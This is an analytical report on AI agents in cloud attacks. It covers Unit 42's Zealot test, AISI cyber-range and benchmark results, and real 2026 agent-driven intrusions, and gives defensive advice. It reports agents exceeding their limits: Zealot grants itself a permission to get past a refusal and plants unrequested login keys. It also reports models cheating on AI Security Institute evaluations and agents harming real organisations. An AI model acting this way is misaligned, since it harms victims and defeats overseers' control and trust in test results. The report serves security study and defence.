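In April 2026, Unit 42 published a test in which Zealot, a multi-agent system it had built, stole data from a Google Cloud environment that the researchers had deliberately weakened. Because Unit 42 built the attacker, we know that AI carried out the attack, whereas the logs from the AWS account could not show how much of that attack an AI agent had carried out. But the test had no real victim, so the value of the result depends on how the researchers set it up.

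### The question and the set-up

Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign prompted the work. Unit 42 wanted to know whether agents could run a cloud attack from start to finish or still needed a person at each decision, and where they fell short of skilled human intruders.

The researchers set up an isolated environment with deliberate weaknesses and started Zealot on a virtual machine inside it. In a single short instruction, they told Zealot what kind of machine it was on and asked it to steal sensitive data from BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large tables. They did not tell it how to do this.

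It still gave Zealot two advantages. Zealot began with a foothold in the victim's cloud, which an intruder normally has to gain first, so the test didn't measure how well an agent breaks in from the internet. Unit 42 calls a later stage of the run "initial access", but Zealot was then moving between internal machines, which is closer to lateral movement. Zealot was also told which service held the data, whereas someone attacking Marlow Parcels would first have to find where the company kept its customer records.

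### One supervisor and three specialists

Zealot consists of a supervisor agent and three specialists. The infrastructure agent maps networks and looks for machines, the application agent probes websites and other web software for flaws and credentials, and the cloud agent uses stolen credentials to examine permissions and reach data. The supervisor reviews progress, picks the next specialist and writes it an instruction. The specialist works out how to carry it out and reports back, and the cycle repeats.

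A shared record holds what the agents have found, including machines, credentials and stolen data, along with the goals they have met. All the agents add to it, but only the supervisor sees all of it. If the application agent stole a credential from Marlow's website and recorded it, the supervisor could tell the cloud agent to test what it gave access to, and the cloud agent would do so without being told how it was obtained.

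Unit 42 preferred this design because decentralised agents were hard to control and tended to repeat or undo each other's work. It deliberately kept the specialists ignorant of the wider operation so that they had less to distract them. The researchers also found the record more reliable than passing along a growing message history, which could confuse the agents. The design can also save money, because cheap models can do the repetitive technical work while a stronger one supervises. These are the researchers' impressions from building the system, and they published no measurements comparing the designs.

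The supervisor also slows Zealot down, because the specialist agents take turns instead of working at the same time. An attacker could regain some of the lost speed by running several copies against different targets.

The researchers divided the work among agents by expertise rather than by stage of intrusion, partly because attacks rarely go through the stages in order. In their tests, the first service account that Zealot took over had few permissions. The cloud agent then detected a connection to another network, and the supervisor sent the infrastructure agent back to explore it. There Zealot found a vulnerable application and, through it, a second service account with much broader permissions, which a system that treated reconnaissance as finished would have missed.

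### From one machine to the data

The run that Unit 42 describes in most detail took a more direct route. The infrastructure agent scanned around its own machine and found a connected network, where a second virtual machine was running a web application. Companies connect networks so that their internal systems can communicate, but limiting the traffic allowed across this connection might have stopped the attack early.

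The application agent found that the web application had the same kind of flaw as Marlow's tracking website. It used the flaw to get the machine's service account credential from the metadata service. As at Marlow, fixing the application or restricting the metadata service would have prevented this.

With this credential, the cloud agent listed the account's permissions and the datasets in BigQuery. It chose a dataset labelled "production", a term for systems in live use, because the label suggested sensitive data. When Google Cloud refused its request to read the data, the agent created a new file store and exported a table into it. The service account lacked permission to read the files in the new store, so the agent granted itself a role with that permission and completed the theft.

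The agent got past the refusal because the permissions were inconsistent. The service account couldn't read the data directly, but it could export the data and change who was allowed to read the copy. Removing either of those permissions would have blocked this route. Unit 42 doesn't say whether its researchers planned the route when they set up the environment. If they didn't, the run is stronger evidence that the agent can adapt.

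Palo Alto Networks lists a copy to an outside project among the alerts its products can raise for Zealot's behaviour, so the new store may have been outside the victim's part of Google Cloud. If so, a rule limiting where the table could be sent would have stopped the theft even this late.

### Stuck agents and an unrequested way back in

The agents sometimes got stuck in loops until a person intervened. The infrastructure agent, for example, often fixated on a network address that looked interesting and spent a lot of time and resources examining it before concluding that it was irrelevant, which a human observer could see at once.

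The supervisor was supposed to provide the wider view that a specialist lacked, but it evidently didn't always do so. The design may have contributed to the problem, because a specialist that receives only its own instruction has little basis for judging whether a machine matters to the operation, and the supervisor can't redirect it until it reports back. Unit 42 doesn't test this explanation.

Zealot therefore rates as supervised rather than fully autonomous on the scale of autonomy, at least in the tests where people had to intervene to get it back on track. An attacker could tolerate much wasted effort by running several copies and returning to whichever had succeeded. In a monitored account, though, an exhaustive search of an irrelevant machine gives defenders more activity to notice.

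The other surprise was that Zealot, after compromising a virtual machine, planted keys that would let it log in again later. Nobody had asked it to do this. Under its instructions, the mission ended once it had the data, so it had no need for lasting access.

Unit 42 describes this as a sign of "emergent intelligence", in which an agent invents attacks that might not occur to a person following a standard procedure. SecurityWeek's *AI Can Autonomously Hack Cloud Systems With Minimal Oversight* also presented it as improvisation. But human intruders routinely secure a way back in, and creating a new administrator in the AWS account served the same purpose. A model trained on many descriptions of hacking could easily reproduce the step from them. So although the episode is good evidence that an agent may exceed its instructions, it does little to show that an agent can invent a new kind of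 attack.

Cancelling the stolen cloud credential would not remove a login key on a machine, so a victim that dealt only with the data theft could leave the intruder a way in. A company that tests its own defences with agents faces a similar risk, because an agent could leave an opening that nobody requested or knows to close.

### What Unit 42 left out

A single successful run shows that agents can connect all these steps. Unit 42 did not publish the details a reader would need to judge how likely such an attack is to succeed elsewhere.

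| Detail | What Unit 42 published |
|---|---|
| Models behind the agents | No names |
| Number of runs | No count, though it refers to "tests" |
| Success rate | None |
| Human interventions | Several, with no count |
| Run time | None |
| Active defenders | No mention of any |
| Comparison with human attackers | No measurements |

Unit 42 claims that tools like Zealot use familiar misconfigurations "faster and more consistently than a human attacker would". Supporting that claim would require times for both and a success rate. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether Zealot usually succeeded or whether the researchers described the best of many attempts.

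The missing model names matter because tests of many models have found that they differ widely in hacking ability. If a cheap, older model was enough to run Zealot, many more attackers could do the same than if it needed the strongest model available in early 2026. The omission also makes the test hard to repeat, even though Unit 42 says it aims to provide a "transparent, reproducible framework". Withholding parts of a working attack tool is reasonable, but outsiders then have to take the result largely on trust.

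It is also unclear how Zealot would have fared against someone trying to stop it. Palo Alto Networks lists eight kinds of alert that its own products can raise for Zealot's behaviour, including unusual use of the metadata service and bursts of queries about permissions, so the attack was apparently quite visible. But an alert helps only if a person or an automated system acts on it in time, and Unit 42 doesn't describe any attempt to do so during the test.

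Heath Renfrow, co-founder of the cyberattack recovery company Fenix24, made a related objection in SC Media's *AI-driven cloud attacks reach ‘functional’ maturity, says Unit 42*. He called the test valuable but said it showed AI using known techniques in a "pre-weakened environment" with a clear objective and enough tools, not autonomous hacking in the real world.

Unit 42 says that the weaknesses Zealot used, such as overbroad roles and exposed metadata services, exist in most cloud environments, but it gives no figures. Even if each weakness is common, a real account might not have all of them in a chain that leads from the intruder's first machine to the valuable data. The researchers knew that their test environment contained at least one such chain because they had built it.

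Real cases soon weakened the other part of Renfrow's objection. Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, describe an intrusion in which an attacker's agents worked through a company's network in less than 10 hours. By October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was advising companies on intruders who used agent frameworks made for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Zealot is the same type of tool. These cases make it more plausible that a system like Zealot would work outside a laboratory, though Zealot's success rate is still unknown.

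Unit 42 also concludes that an agent can now coordinate operations that once required specialised expertise. The test provides little evidence that AI helps less skilled intruders most, although this conclusion would support that idea. Security specialists built Zealot, chose its tools, worked out which designs failed and intervened when it got stuck. A novice would need somebody else to do most of that work. Unit 42 expects criminals to start selling such abilities as a service, which would give novices access to them.

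### Whether AI only speeds up known attacks

The researchers' main conclusion is that AI "does not necessarily create new attack surfaces", or places where an intruder could attack, but acts as a "force multiplier" by greatly speeding up the exploitation of known misconfigurations. This is plausible, but the test could not establish it. The researchers planted familiar kinds of weakness for Zealot to find, so the test doesn't show what it would have done in an environment without them. They also didn't give the same task to people working without AI, so they couldn't measure how much it multiplies an attacker's efforts.

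Unit 42's interpretation of the login keys also conflicts with the main conclusion. If the agent was inventing attacks that might never occur to a person, AI would be doing more than speeding up old ones. Interpreting the keys as a routine step that nobody had requested fits the conclusion better.

Evidence from real attacks mostly supports the researchers. Neither the espionage campaign nor the AWS intrusion relied on fundamentally new techniques. Cruz and colleagues also found that the attacker they studied had not needed a new zero-day and stood out for efficiency.

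The conclusion holds better for misconfigurations than for software flaws. In the same month as the Zealot report, Palo Alto Networks joined Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and other technology companies use Anthropic's Mythos model to find and fix software flaws. Unit 42 estimated at the time that attackers would have the same capabilities within a year (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). A model that finds an unknown flaw doesn't create it, but it does expose companies that could otherwise have relied on nobody knowing about it.

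Even if AI only makes attacks faster, it can change which weaknesses matter. A company may ignore a minor misconfiguration because an intruder would need days of tedious work to combine it with others. Unit 42 argues that such misconfigurations become critical when an agent can find and connect them in seconds. Kevin Surace, chair of the security company TokenCore, similarly said in SC Media that ordinary misconfigurations now carry far more risk than most security teams assume.

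Palo Alto Networks profits when companies believe this. The Zealot report promotes the company's products at the beginning and the end, and warns that detection systems tuned to human attackers struggle with agents while presenting the company's own as able to detect them. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025) had already promoted an earlier attack framework by claiming that agents could make attacks 100 times faster. The company's claims about speed and detection therefore need outside evidence more than its basic advice does. Checking permissions, restricting the metadata service and applying least privilege would have hindered Zealot whatever its speed, and companies can do all three with settings their cloud providers already offer.

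## What controlled tests show about AI hacking ability

Unit 42 did not name the models behind Zealot or say how often it succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has tested many models on the same simulated attack and published their names and success rates. No model finished the attack before April 2026, but at least five had by August. The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one, so the results are better evidence of what models can do against weak targets than against strong ones.

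### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

Many tests of hacking ability are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. A challenge usually tests one skill, but an intruder has to combine many. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI moved on to simulated networks, called cyber ranges, because CTF challenges were too simple and unrealistic and seldom represented defensive monitoring.

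AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and tries to take over all of it. AISI's experts planted weaknesses that form a 32-step route to that goal. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes nine milestones on this route, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover.

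A run's score is the number of steps the agent completes, and AISI usually averages the scores of ten runs. The steps follow one another, so an agent that fails at one hard step never shows whether it could have managed the later ones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. The steps vary in length, so an agent that completes 16 of them hasn't necessarily done ten hours of expert work.

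Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of that size cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. These prices are for each attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Opus 4.6 did not finish in any of its ten attempts, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the best models when Anthropic released it.

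### From partial progress to full takeover

The oldest models on AISI's chart, such as GPT-4o, stopped making progress early. The table gives results for some later models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI later jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

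| Model | Reported | Attempts that finished | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos 5, early versions | June 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | None reported | 11 |
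| Kimi K3 | August 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Individual attempts varied widely around these averages. In April, Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps over ten attempts, including 96 in the three attempts that completed the full attack. The other seven stopped after about 18 steps on average, only slightly further than Opus 4.6 got. Much of the improvement came from a few runs that got past the point where the others stalled and completed the attack.

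By August, the leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps. Of the two most reliable, one had finished six in ten attempts and the other seven in ten. Their failed attempts probably also got past step 20.

Small error rates matter a lot in a chain this long. If an agent completed each step 95% of the time and could not retry, it would finish all 32 steps in only about one attempt in five. To finish six attempts in ten, it would need a success rate above 98% at each step. Real agents can retry failed steps, so these figures are only illustrative, but they help explain how a modest gain in reliability could turn partial progress into complete attacks.

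Ten attempts is also a small sample. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be partly luck, but probably not entirely, because the newer version also finished a second range, an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in that range's office systems before reaching the industrial equipment. Mythos 5 failed to finish Cooling Tower.

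An attacker doesn't need a high success rate if failure has few consequences. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one takeover. An attacker may not get five attempts on a real network, because the first could alert its defenders.

In June 2026 Anthropic published AISI's first results from "Doing Life", a similar range with basic defences. Every machine runs antivirus software, older and less secure methods of communication are disabled, and machines sign their messages so that an intruder can't alter them unnoticed. No model had finished the range, but the best attempts reached step 21 of 23. AISI counts this as further evidence that models can get through a small network with basic protection if nobody responds to the attack. The defences may have stopped the best attempts two steps from the end, but the range also has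 a different route from The Last Ones, so comparing the two can't show whether the defences were the cause.

### How long a task AI can complete

AISI also calculates time horizons, because a range with a fixed number of steps can't measure further progress once models regularly finish it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. The tasks are self-contained problems, such as working out what a program does without its source code or exploiting a flaw in a website.

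AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success. This means that Sonnet 4.5 should solve about eight in ten of the problems in AISI's collection that take an expert 16 minutes, though the model itself might need more or less time. It would usually do better on shorter problems and worse on longer ones. The estimate assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on the ranges.

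In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks, which take experts eight to 12 hours each, on every attempt. AISI can no longer tell how long a task must be before such a model starts to fail, so it can't say whether the two models mark a faster trend or a single jump.

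The estimates depend heavily on how AISI chose and timed its tasks. Human experts completed just over a third of them under timed conditions, and AISI relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The long tasks that matter most for the newest models have the fewest timings. To check whether any one model drove the trend before Mythos Preview, AISI left out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But every model attempted the same collection of tasks, so this check can't reveal a problem with the tasks.

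Other researchers have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It estimated a horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at a 50% success rate, which is an easier standard than AISI's 80%. Software engineering results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months. Similar rates across separate sets of tasks are better evidence of rapid growth than any one horizon, but none of these figures measures success against a defended company.

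### Capture-the-flag contests and exploit benchmarks

Results from tests of single skills have quickly become outdated. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 challenges in InterCode-CTF, an early test for AI agents, as Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* In 2024, researchers reported that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a small set of known flaws.

AISI sorts its own CTF challenges into four levels, and the hardest level typically requires at least ten years of experience. No model could complete a challenge at that level before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Strong models now score so high on several older tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic has stopped running Cybench, a widely used test, for this reason, and OpenAI retired two of its earlier tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

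Newer benchmarks focus on writing exploits. ExploitBench contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. It awards points for 16 stages of progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking control of the program. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 earned 78% of the available points and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 40%. CAISI reported 32% for Kimi K3, which never reached the final stage, and OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

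These percentages aren't all directly comparable. OpenAI gave full credit for a vulnerability if any one of five attempts took control of the program, whereas Anthropic based its percentage on three attempts. OpenAI also warned that its score might be too high because the model had probably seen some of the vulnerabilities in training. In one case, GPT-6 Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a version of the test with vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory doesn't explain the whole improvement.

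The choice of benchmark can also change how far apart two models seem. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. In a test of turning Firefox browser crashes into working exploits, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in only 8.8%, though Opus 4.8 often got partway. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's protections, so neither model's score on it predicts success against an ordinary user's browser.

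Outside evaluators have tested models on harder targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges at the highest level, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, however, saw GPT-6 Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system in the laboratory. The findings are hard to compare because the targets differed and OpenAI let its model work for many hours with up to 64 helper agents.

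### Models, scaffolding and reliability

A benchmark score measures a model together with the software around it. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two using 30 web challenges with no published solutions. Claude Code, the general coding agent that the spies had used, solved 19 with Opus 4.5. So did each of the three hacking agents they built around GPT-5, one that worked alone, one with an evaluator that checked its actions, and one with both an evaluator and a planner.

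Claude Code roughly tied with the purpose-built agents, even though the scoring favoured them. They had three tries at each challenge and got credit if any one succeeded, whereas Claude Code had one try. On average, the purpose-built agents solved between 15 and 18 challenges per round, so Claude Code, a general coding agent, may have been slightly better, although one round is too few to be sure. Either way, attackers didn't need specialised agent software to reach this level.

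Adding agents improved the system's consistency more than its capabilities. The agent with a planner and an evaluator solved 16 challenges on all three tries, while the lone agent solved 12. It cost about a third less per challenge but took nearly three times as long. These results independently support Unit 42's view that dividing the work can help. Changing the model mattered more, since a lone agent with the older GPT-4.1 solved only nine challenges.

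All the stronger agents struggled with flaws in a website's business rules, flaws that depend on exact timing, and database flaws that produce no visible response. Bouchari and colleagues, who had solved all 30 challenges by hand, concluded that agents were still below human level and well short of earlier claims. That conclusion applies to models from 2025, and AISI's results show that later models have overtaken them.

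Better scaffolding helped much more in a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen. The firm had 18 models try to break into a corporate network, and only Claude Mythos finished, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. When the firm gave attack software to the model it had ranked 15th, that model matched the leader. Good scaffolding can sometimes make up for a weaker model, so a low score with basic tools is poor evidence that a model is safe.

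The choice of which models to test can decide the result. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten challenges, each on its own virtual machine, and the best model completed only 35% of the intermediate checkpoints. The researchers excluded models above a modest price, which ruled out some of the strongest. The result therefore shows what cheaper models could do with one simple agent and doesn't establish the limit of AI hacking ability.

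### How the agents got the flag

Most CTF tests check only whether the agent submits the correct flag. Milner and colleagues examined how the agent obtained it. They had six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, attempt 240 challenges from four benchmarks. Two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 (also one of the six), then read the record of each attempt to determine whether the agent had carried out an attack before the flag appeared. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 and mostly agreed with the judges.

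Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags came after a demonstrated exploit. In the other cases, an agent might have found the flag in an exposed file, deduced it or remembered it from training. Counting only demonstrated exploits lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed some of the rankings.

The stricter count probably understates the agents' skill, though. Of 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning, human reviewers judged that the agent had worked out 115 and remembered only nine. An agent that deciphers a coded message by reasoning has shown skill even if it never ran an attack. Milner and colleagues also found that the choice of benchmark explained much more of the variation than the choice of model. This probably means that some challenges have easy routes to the flag, not that some models are unusually prone to taking them.

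Reused challenges are another problem because their solutions may be online. In CTFusion, a study cited by Milner and colleagues, agents scored 14.4% on an established benchmark but 6.3% in live competitions. Letting an agent search the web nearly doubled its score, and several of its flags came from published solutions.

Agents also sometimes break the rules. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* said that all five models used shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions. Some shortcuts exist only in the test and so inflate the score, but others would work for a real intruder, who has no reason to follow the intended route. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, cheating has also done harm outside the test, when agents that AISI was testing acted against real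 people and organisations.

Some newer tests reduce these problems. ExploitGym, a benchmark OpenAI uses, counts a success only if the agent takes control of the target and a separate AI judge confirms that it used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's version also keeps the agent offline so it can't look up an answer.

### What the tests leave out

The table shows how common features of these tests are likely to distort the results, compared with an attack on a real company.

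| Feature of the test | Likely effect on the score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No defenders who respond | Too high | Nobody cancels a stolen credential or shuts the agent out |
| No penalty for setting off alarms | Too high | The agent can try everything without being careful |
| Planted weaknesses | Too high | At least one complete route is sure to exist |
| Access and a goal from the start | Too high | The agent needn't break in or choose a target |
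| Developers' safeguards off | Too high for ordinary users | Public versions of closed models refuse or block some requests |
| Limits on tokens | Too low | Scores were still rising at AISI's limit |
| Basic scaffolding and no human help | Too low | An attacker can supply better tools and advice |
| No realistic cloud permissions | Unclear | Cloud accounts make some steps easier and others harder |

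The lack of defenders is probably the most important omission. AISI's ranges record detections, but nobody acts on them. This could matter a lot, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in Irregular's shorter simulations of network attacks, but only 52% of the time in those about evading detection. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would measure the effect of defenders directly.

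*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested lateral movement in a Windows network with security software on its machines, a setting closer to an ordinary office. The agents often failed because they gave faulty commands, mishandled credentials or lost track of what they had done, though some failures came from instability in the test network. They did best with a plan written by an expert. This supports the view that tests without human help understate what a skilled attacker can do with an agent, since the attacker could supply the plan and leave the agent to carry it out.

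Results from tests with planted weaknesses apply better to some networks than others. AISI models its planted weaknesses on common ones, including outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker might find a similar route through a small company's neglected network. AISI judges that the best models can attack small, weakly defended networks once they have access, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. Attackers who don't care which company they attack can look for a network that resembles the test, and defenders can't assume that theirs is different.

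Results from The Last Ones could overstate or understate how well an agent would attack cloud accounts. AISI describes the test in terms of machines and sections of a network, while the attack on Marlow Parcels depended on which role could change which permissions. The cloud might be easier for an agent because one overbroad role may replace a dozen steps between machines. But narrow permissions can limit what a stolen credential gives access to, and the provider can log the agent's requests, which might make the cloud harder.

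In July 2026 AISI described a two-week defensive exercise in which its engineers and security staff used several leading models to search for misconfigurations in a test copy of its own cloud research platform. They found and fixed several real problems. Nobody had planted these, so in that respect the exercise was more realistic than Zealot's test. But it was not a scored benchmark, AISI's staff worked alongside the models, and finding a misconfiguration is much easier than linking several into a complete intrusion without being stopped.

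## Attackers' use of agent software against cloud accounts in 2026

In the second quarter of 2026, an intruder broke into an organisation's cloud account and set up AI agents there that collected thousands of third parties' credentials in under six hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group described the case on 8 September in *From Prompting to Autonomy*, and other security companies published similar cases that year. Unlike Unit 42's and AISI's tests, these intrusions had real victims. They show that agents can work against live systems, but not how often they succeed, because nobody has counted the failures.

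### Six hours inside another organisation's account

Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for clients, traced the operation to a suspected criminal who was after money. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions on how the agents should do the job.

The agents then searched for vulnerable systems, harvested credentials and fixed faults as they came up. They also switched between network addresses without being told to. Fixing faults may have saved the most labour, because scanning many unfamiliar systems keeps producing errors that a script's author did not foresee, and somebody normally has to read them and repair the script. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers saw no new hacking technique in the campaign but thought it significant for its speed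 and the agents' independence.

The six hours probably leave out some of the human work. ITPro opens by reporting that the agents also broke into the cloud account, but its fuller description puts the break-in before the agents started, as does SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Someone had also prepared the playbooks beforehand, though an attacker can reuse them, as the spies reused the framework they had built around Claude Code.

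The harm from "thousands of credentials" is also hard to estimate. One badly protected server can hold dozens of keys and passwords, some long expired, so the number of organisations affected could be far smaller than the number of credentials.

Running the agents from the victim's account disguised where the attack came from. Many defenders block network addresses that criminals are known to use, but they can't easily block the addresses of ordinary companies, because customers and suppliers use those too. If the attacker had used Marlow Parcels' account, the targets would have seen traffic from a delivery firm. Anyone who traced it would have reached Marlow first, and Marlow would have paid for the computing.

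The disguise is much less effective from inside the account. Marlow could notice programs it had not installed and a jump in outgoing traffic, if somebody was watching. CyberInsider advises companies to restrict cloud credentials tightly, replace exposed ones and monitor for unusual computing and API use. Limiting which outside systems a machine may contact would also have hindered the scan, since few companies' servers need to contact thousands of unfamiliar systems.

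Attackers can also use a victim's cloud account to hide from AI companies. Google suspects that UNC6508, its label for a group linked to China, ran open-weight models inside compromised cloud accounts. The group's prompts would then not have passed through a commercial AI service that might have been monitoring them. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign only because the spies were using Claude, and no model developer could have detected UNC6508 that way.

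### Collecting keys in bulk

The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an AI-assisted operation that gathered credentials on a scale similar to that of the six-hour campaign. Investigators reconstructed the operation from a server the attacker had left open to the internet. The logs indicated more than 900 confirmed compromises. The attacker had taken credentials for cloud services, AI providers, payment platforms and databases, and was apparently testing and sorting them to find the most useful.

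The operation depended mainly on React2Shell, a vulnerability in a popular framework for building websites. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that attackers were exploiting it within days of its disclosure. Prompt patching would have protected most of the 900 victims, assuming the attacker used this flaw against them after the patch came out.

The DFIR Report thought the system could scan millions of targets. If it scanned even one million, 900 successes would be a rate of less than one in a thousand. That rate is good enough for a thief who wants any working key, but not for a spy who wants one particular ministry's files. Unreliable agents are therefore suited to bulk theft, where it doesn't matter which targets they fail on.

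Attackers also have to sort the credentials they steal. Google Threat Intelligence Group found another exposed server, which ran an agent-based reconnaissance platform called "Recon". CyberInsider says that Recon later appeared as a dashboard that could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets. An ordinary script can test whether a key works, but an agent might also estimate its value, for instance by recognising that it belongs to a bank's live system rather than a student's project.

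These collections can supply the first step of a cloud intrusion. Google Cloud found that identity compromise underpinned 83% of the compromises it examined from the second half of 2025, and the eight-minute takeover in November 2025 began with a single leaked key. The person who steals a key may not be the one who uses it, so a company might not see the intrusion until weeks after the theft. Cancelling exposed keys, or using credentials that expire within hours, leaves the thief with fewer working credentials by then.

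### Weeks of work in days or hours

Sygnia, an Israeli security company, investigated a lone attacker who used AI to compromise a company's AWS environment in about 72 hours and tried to extort money from it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* reports Sygnia's view that the attack would have taken weeks without AI. The attacker exploited weaknesses in how the victim managed its secrets and identities, and used no zero-days or new malware.

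The attacker moved through the victim's applications, cloud infrastructure and source code, and through the automated systems that build and release its software. Build systems are valuable to intruders because they often hold credentials for everything they update. Giving the build systems only the permissions they needed, and keeping long-lived keys out of source code, would have made it harder for the attacker to spread.

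OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* states that the attacker extorted the victim, while ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) mentions only an attempt. Both are second-hand summaries of Sygnia's research, so the safer reading is that the attacker demanded money and may or may not have received it.

Sygnia inferred the use of AI from what the attacker left behind. A summary posted on Elektrine lists custom scripts, neatly organized reports and many actions running in parallel. In one instance, according to Forkast, the attacker used keys to four different accounts from the same source. The reports are the strongest evidence, since a lone criminal has little reason to write formal reports to himself, while language models produce them readily and agents use notes to keep track of a task. Parallel activity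 is weaker evidence. As in the eight-minute takeover, none of these signs establishes how many decisions the attacker left to the AI.

In the AI-assisted attack that Cruz and colleagues at Unit 42 investigated, the attacker said during negotiations that the operation had used leading AI models and agent frameworks made for attacking. That is better evidence than the style of a script, but an extortionist gains from seeming powerful, because a frightened victim may pay sooner. The attack's speed supports the claim. The attacker used more than 50 known techniques in less than 10 hours, which Unit 42 estimates would normally have taken human teams about two weeks.

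After the initial break-in, the agents mapped the company's internal systems, searched its source code and obtained root credentials, which give the highest level of access. They also started unauthorised software builds and took the master keys to the victim's AI systems in the cloud. Requiring a person to approve builds and storing master keys where a build system can't read them could have blocked some of these steps.

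| | Google's six-hour case | Sygnia's case | Unit 42's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Suspected criminal | Lone extortionist | Extortionist |
| Access | One organisation's cloud account, then vulnerable systems elsewhere | Poorly controlled secrets and identities | Source code, root credentials and build systems |
| Known human part | Prompt and playbooks | One person ran the operation | Negotiation with the victim |
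| Time | Under 6 hours | About 72 hours | Under 10 hours |
| Harm | Thousands of third-party credentials stolen | Broad compromise of an AWS environment, then extortion | Source code searched and master keys taken |
| Evidence of AI | Agent instructions and prompt | Scripts, reports and parallel activity | Attacker's own statement, and the pace |

The three times can't be ranked because the first covers a broad search for easy targets, while the other two cover intrusions into single organisations of unknown size and security.

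The time saved is less certain than the time taken. Investigators can read an attack's start and end times from logs, but "weeks" and "two weeks" are experts' guesses about how long it would have taken without AI. Two weeks of human work is about 80 working hours per person, so finishing in 10 hours would be roughly eight times faster than one team working normal days. Comparing 10 hours with all 336 hours in two weeks gives a factor of more than 30, but part of that is because agents can run day and night. The lower factor is similar to Klein and Graham's estimate that one operator with Claude did the work of about ten people, though these are all rough judgements by companies describing their own cases.

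### From testers' tools to attackers' tools

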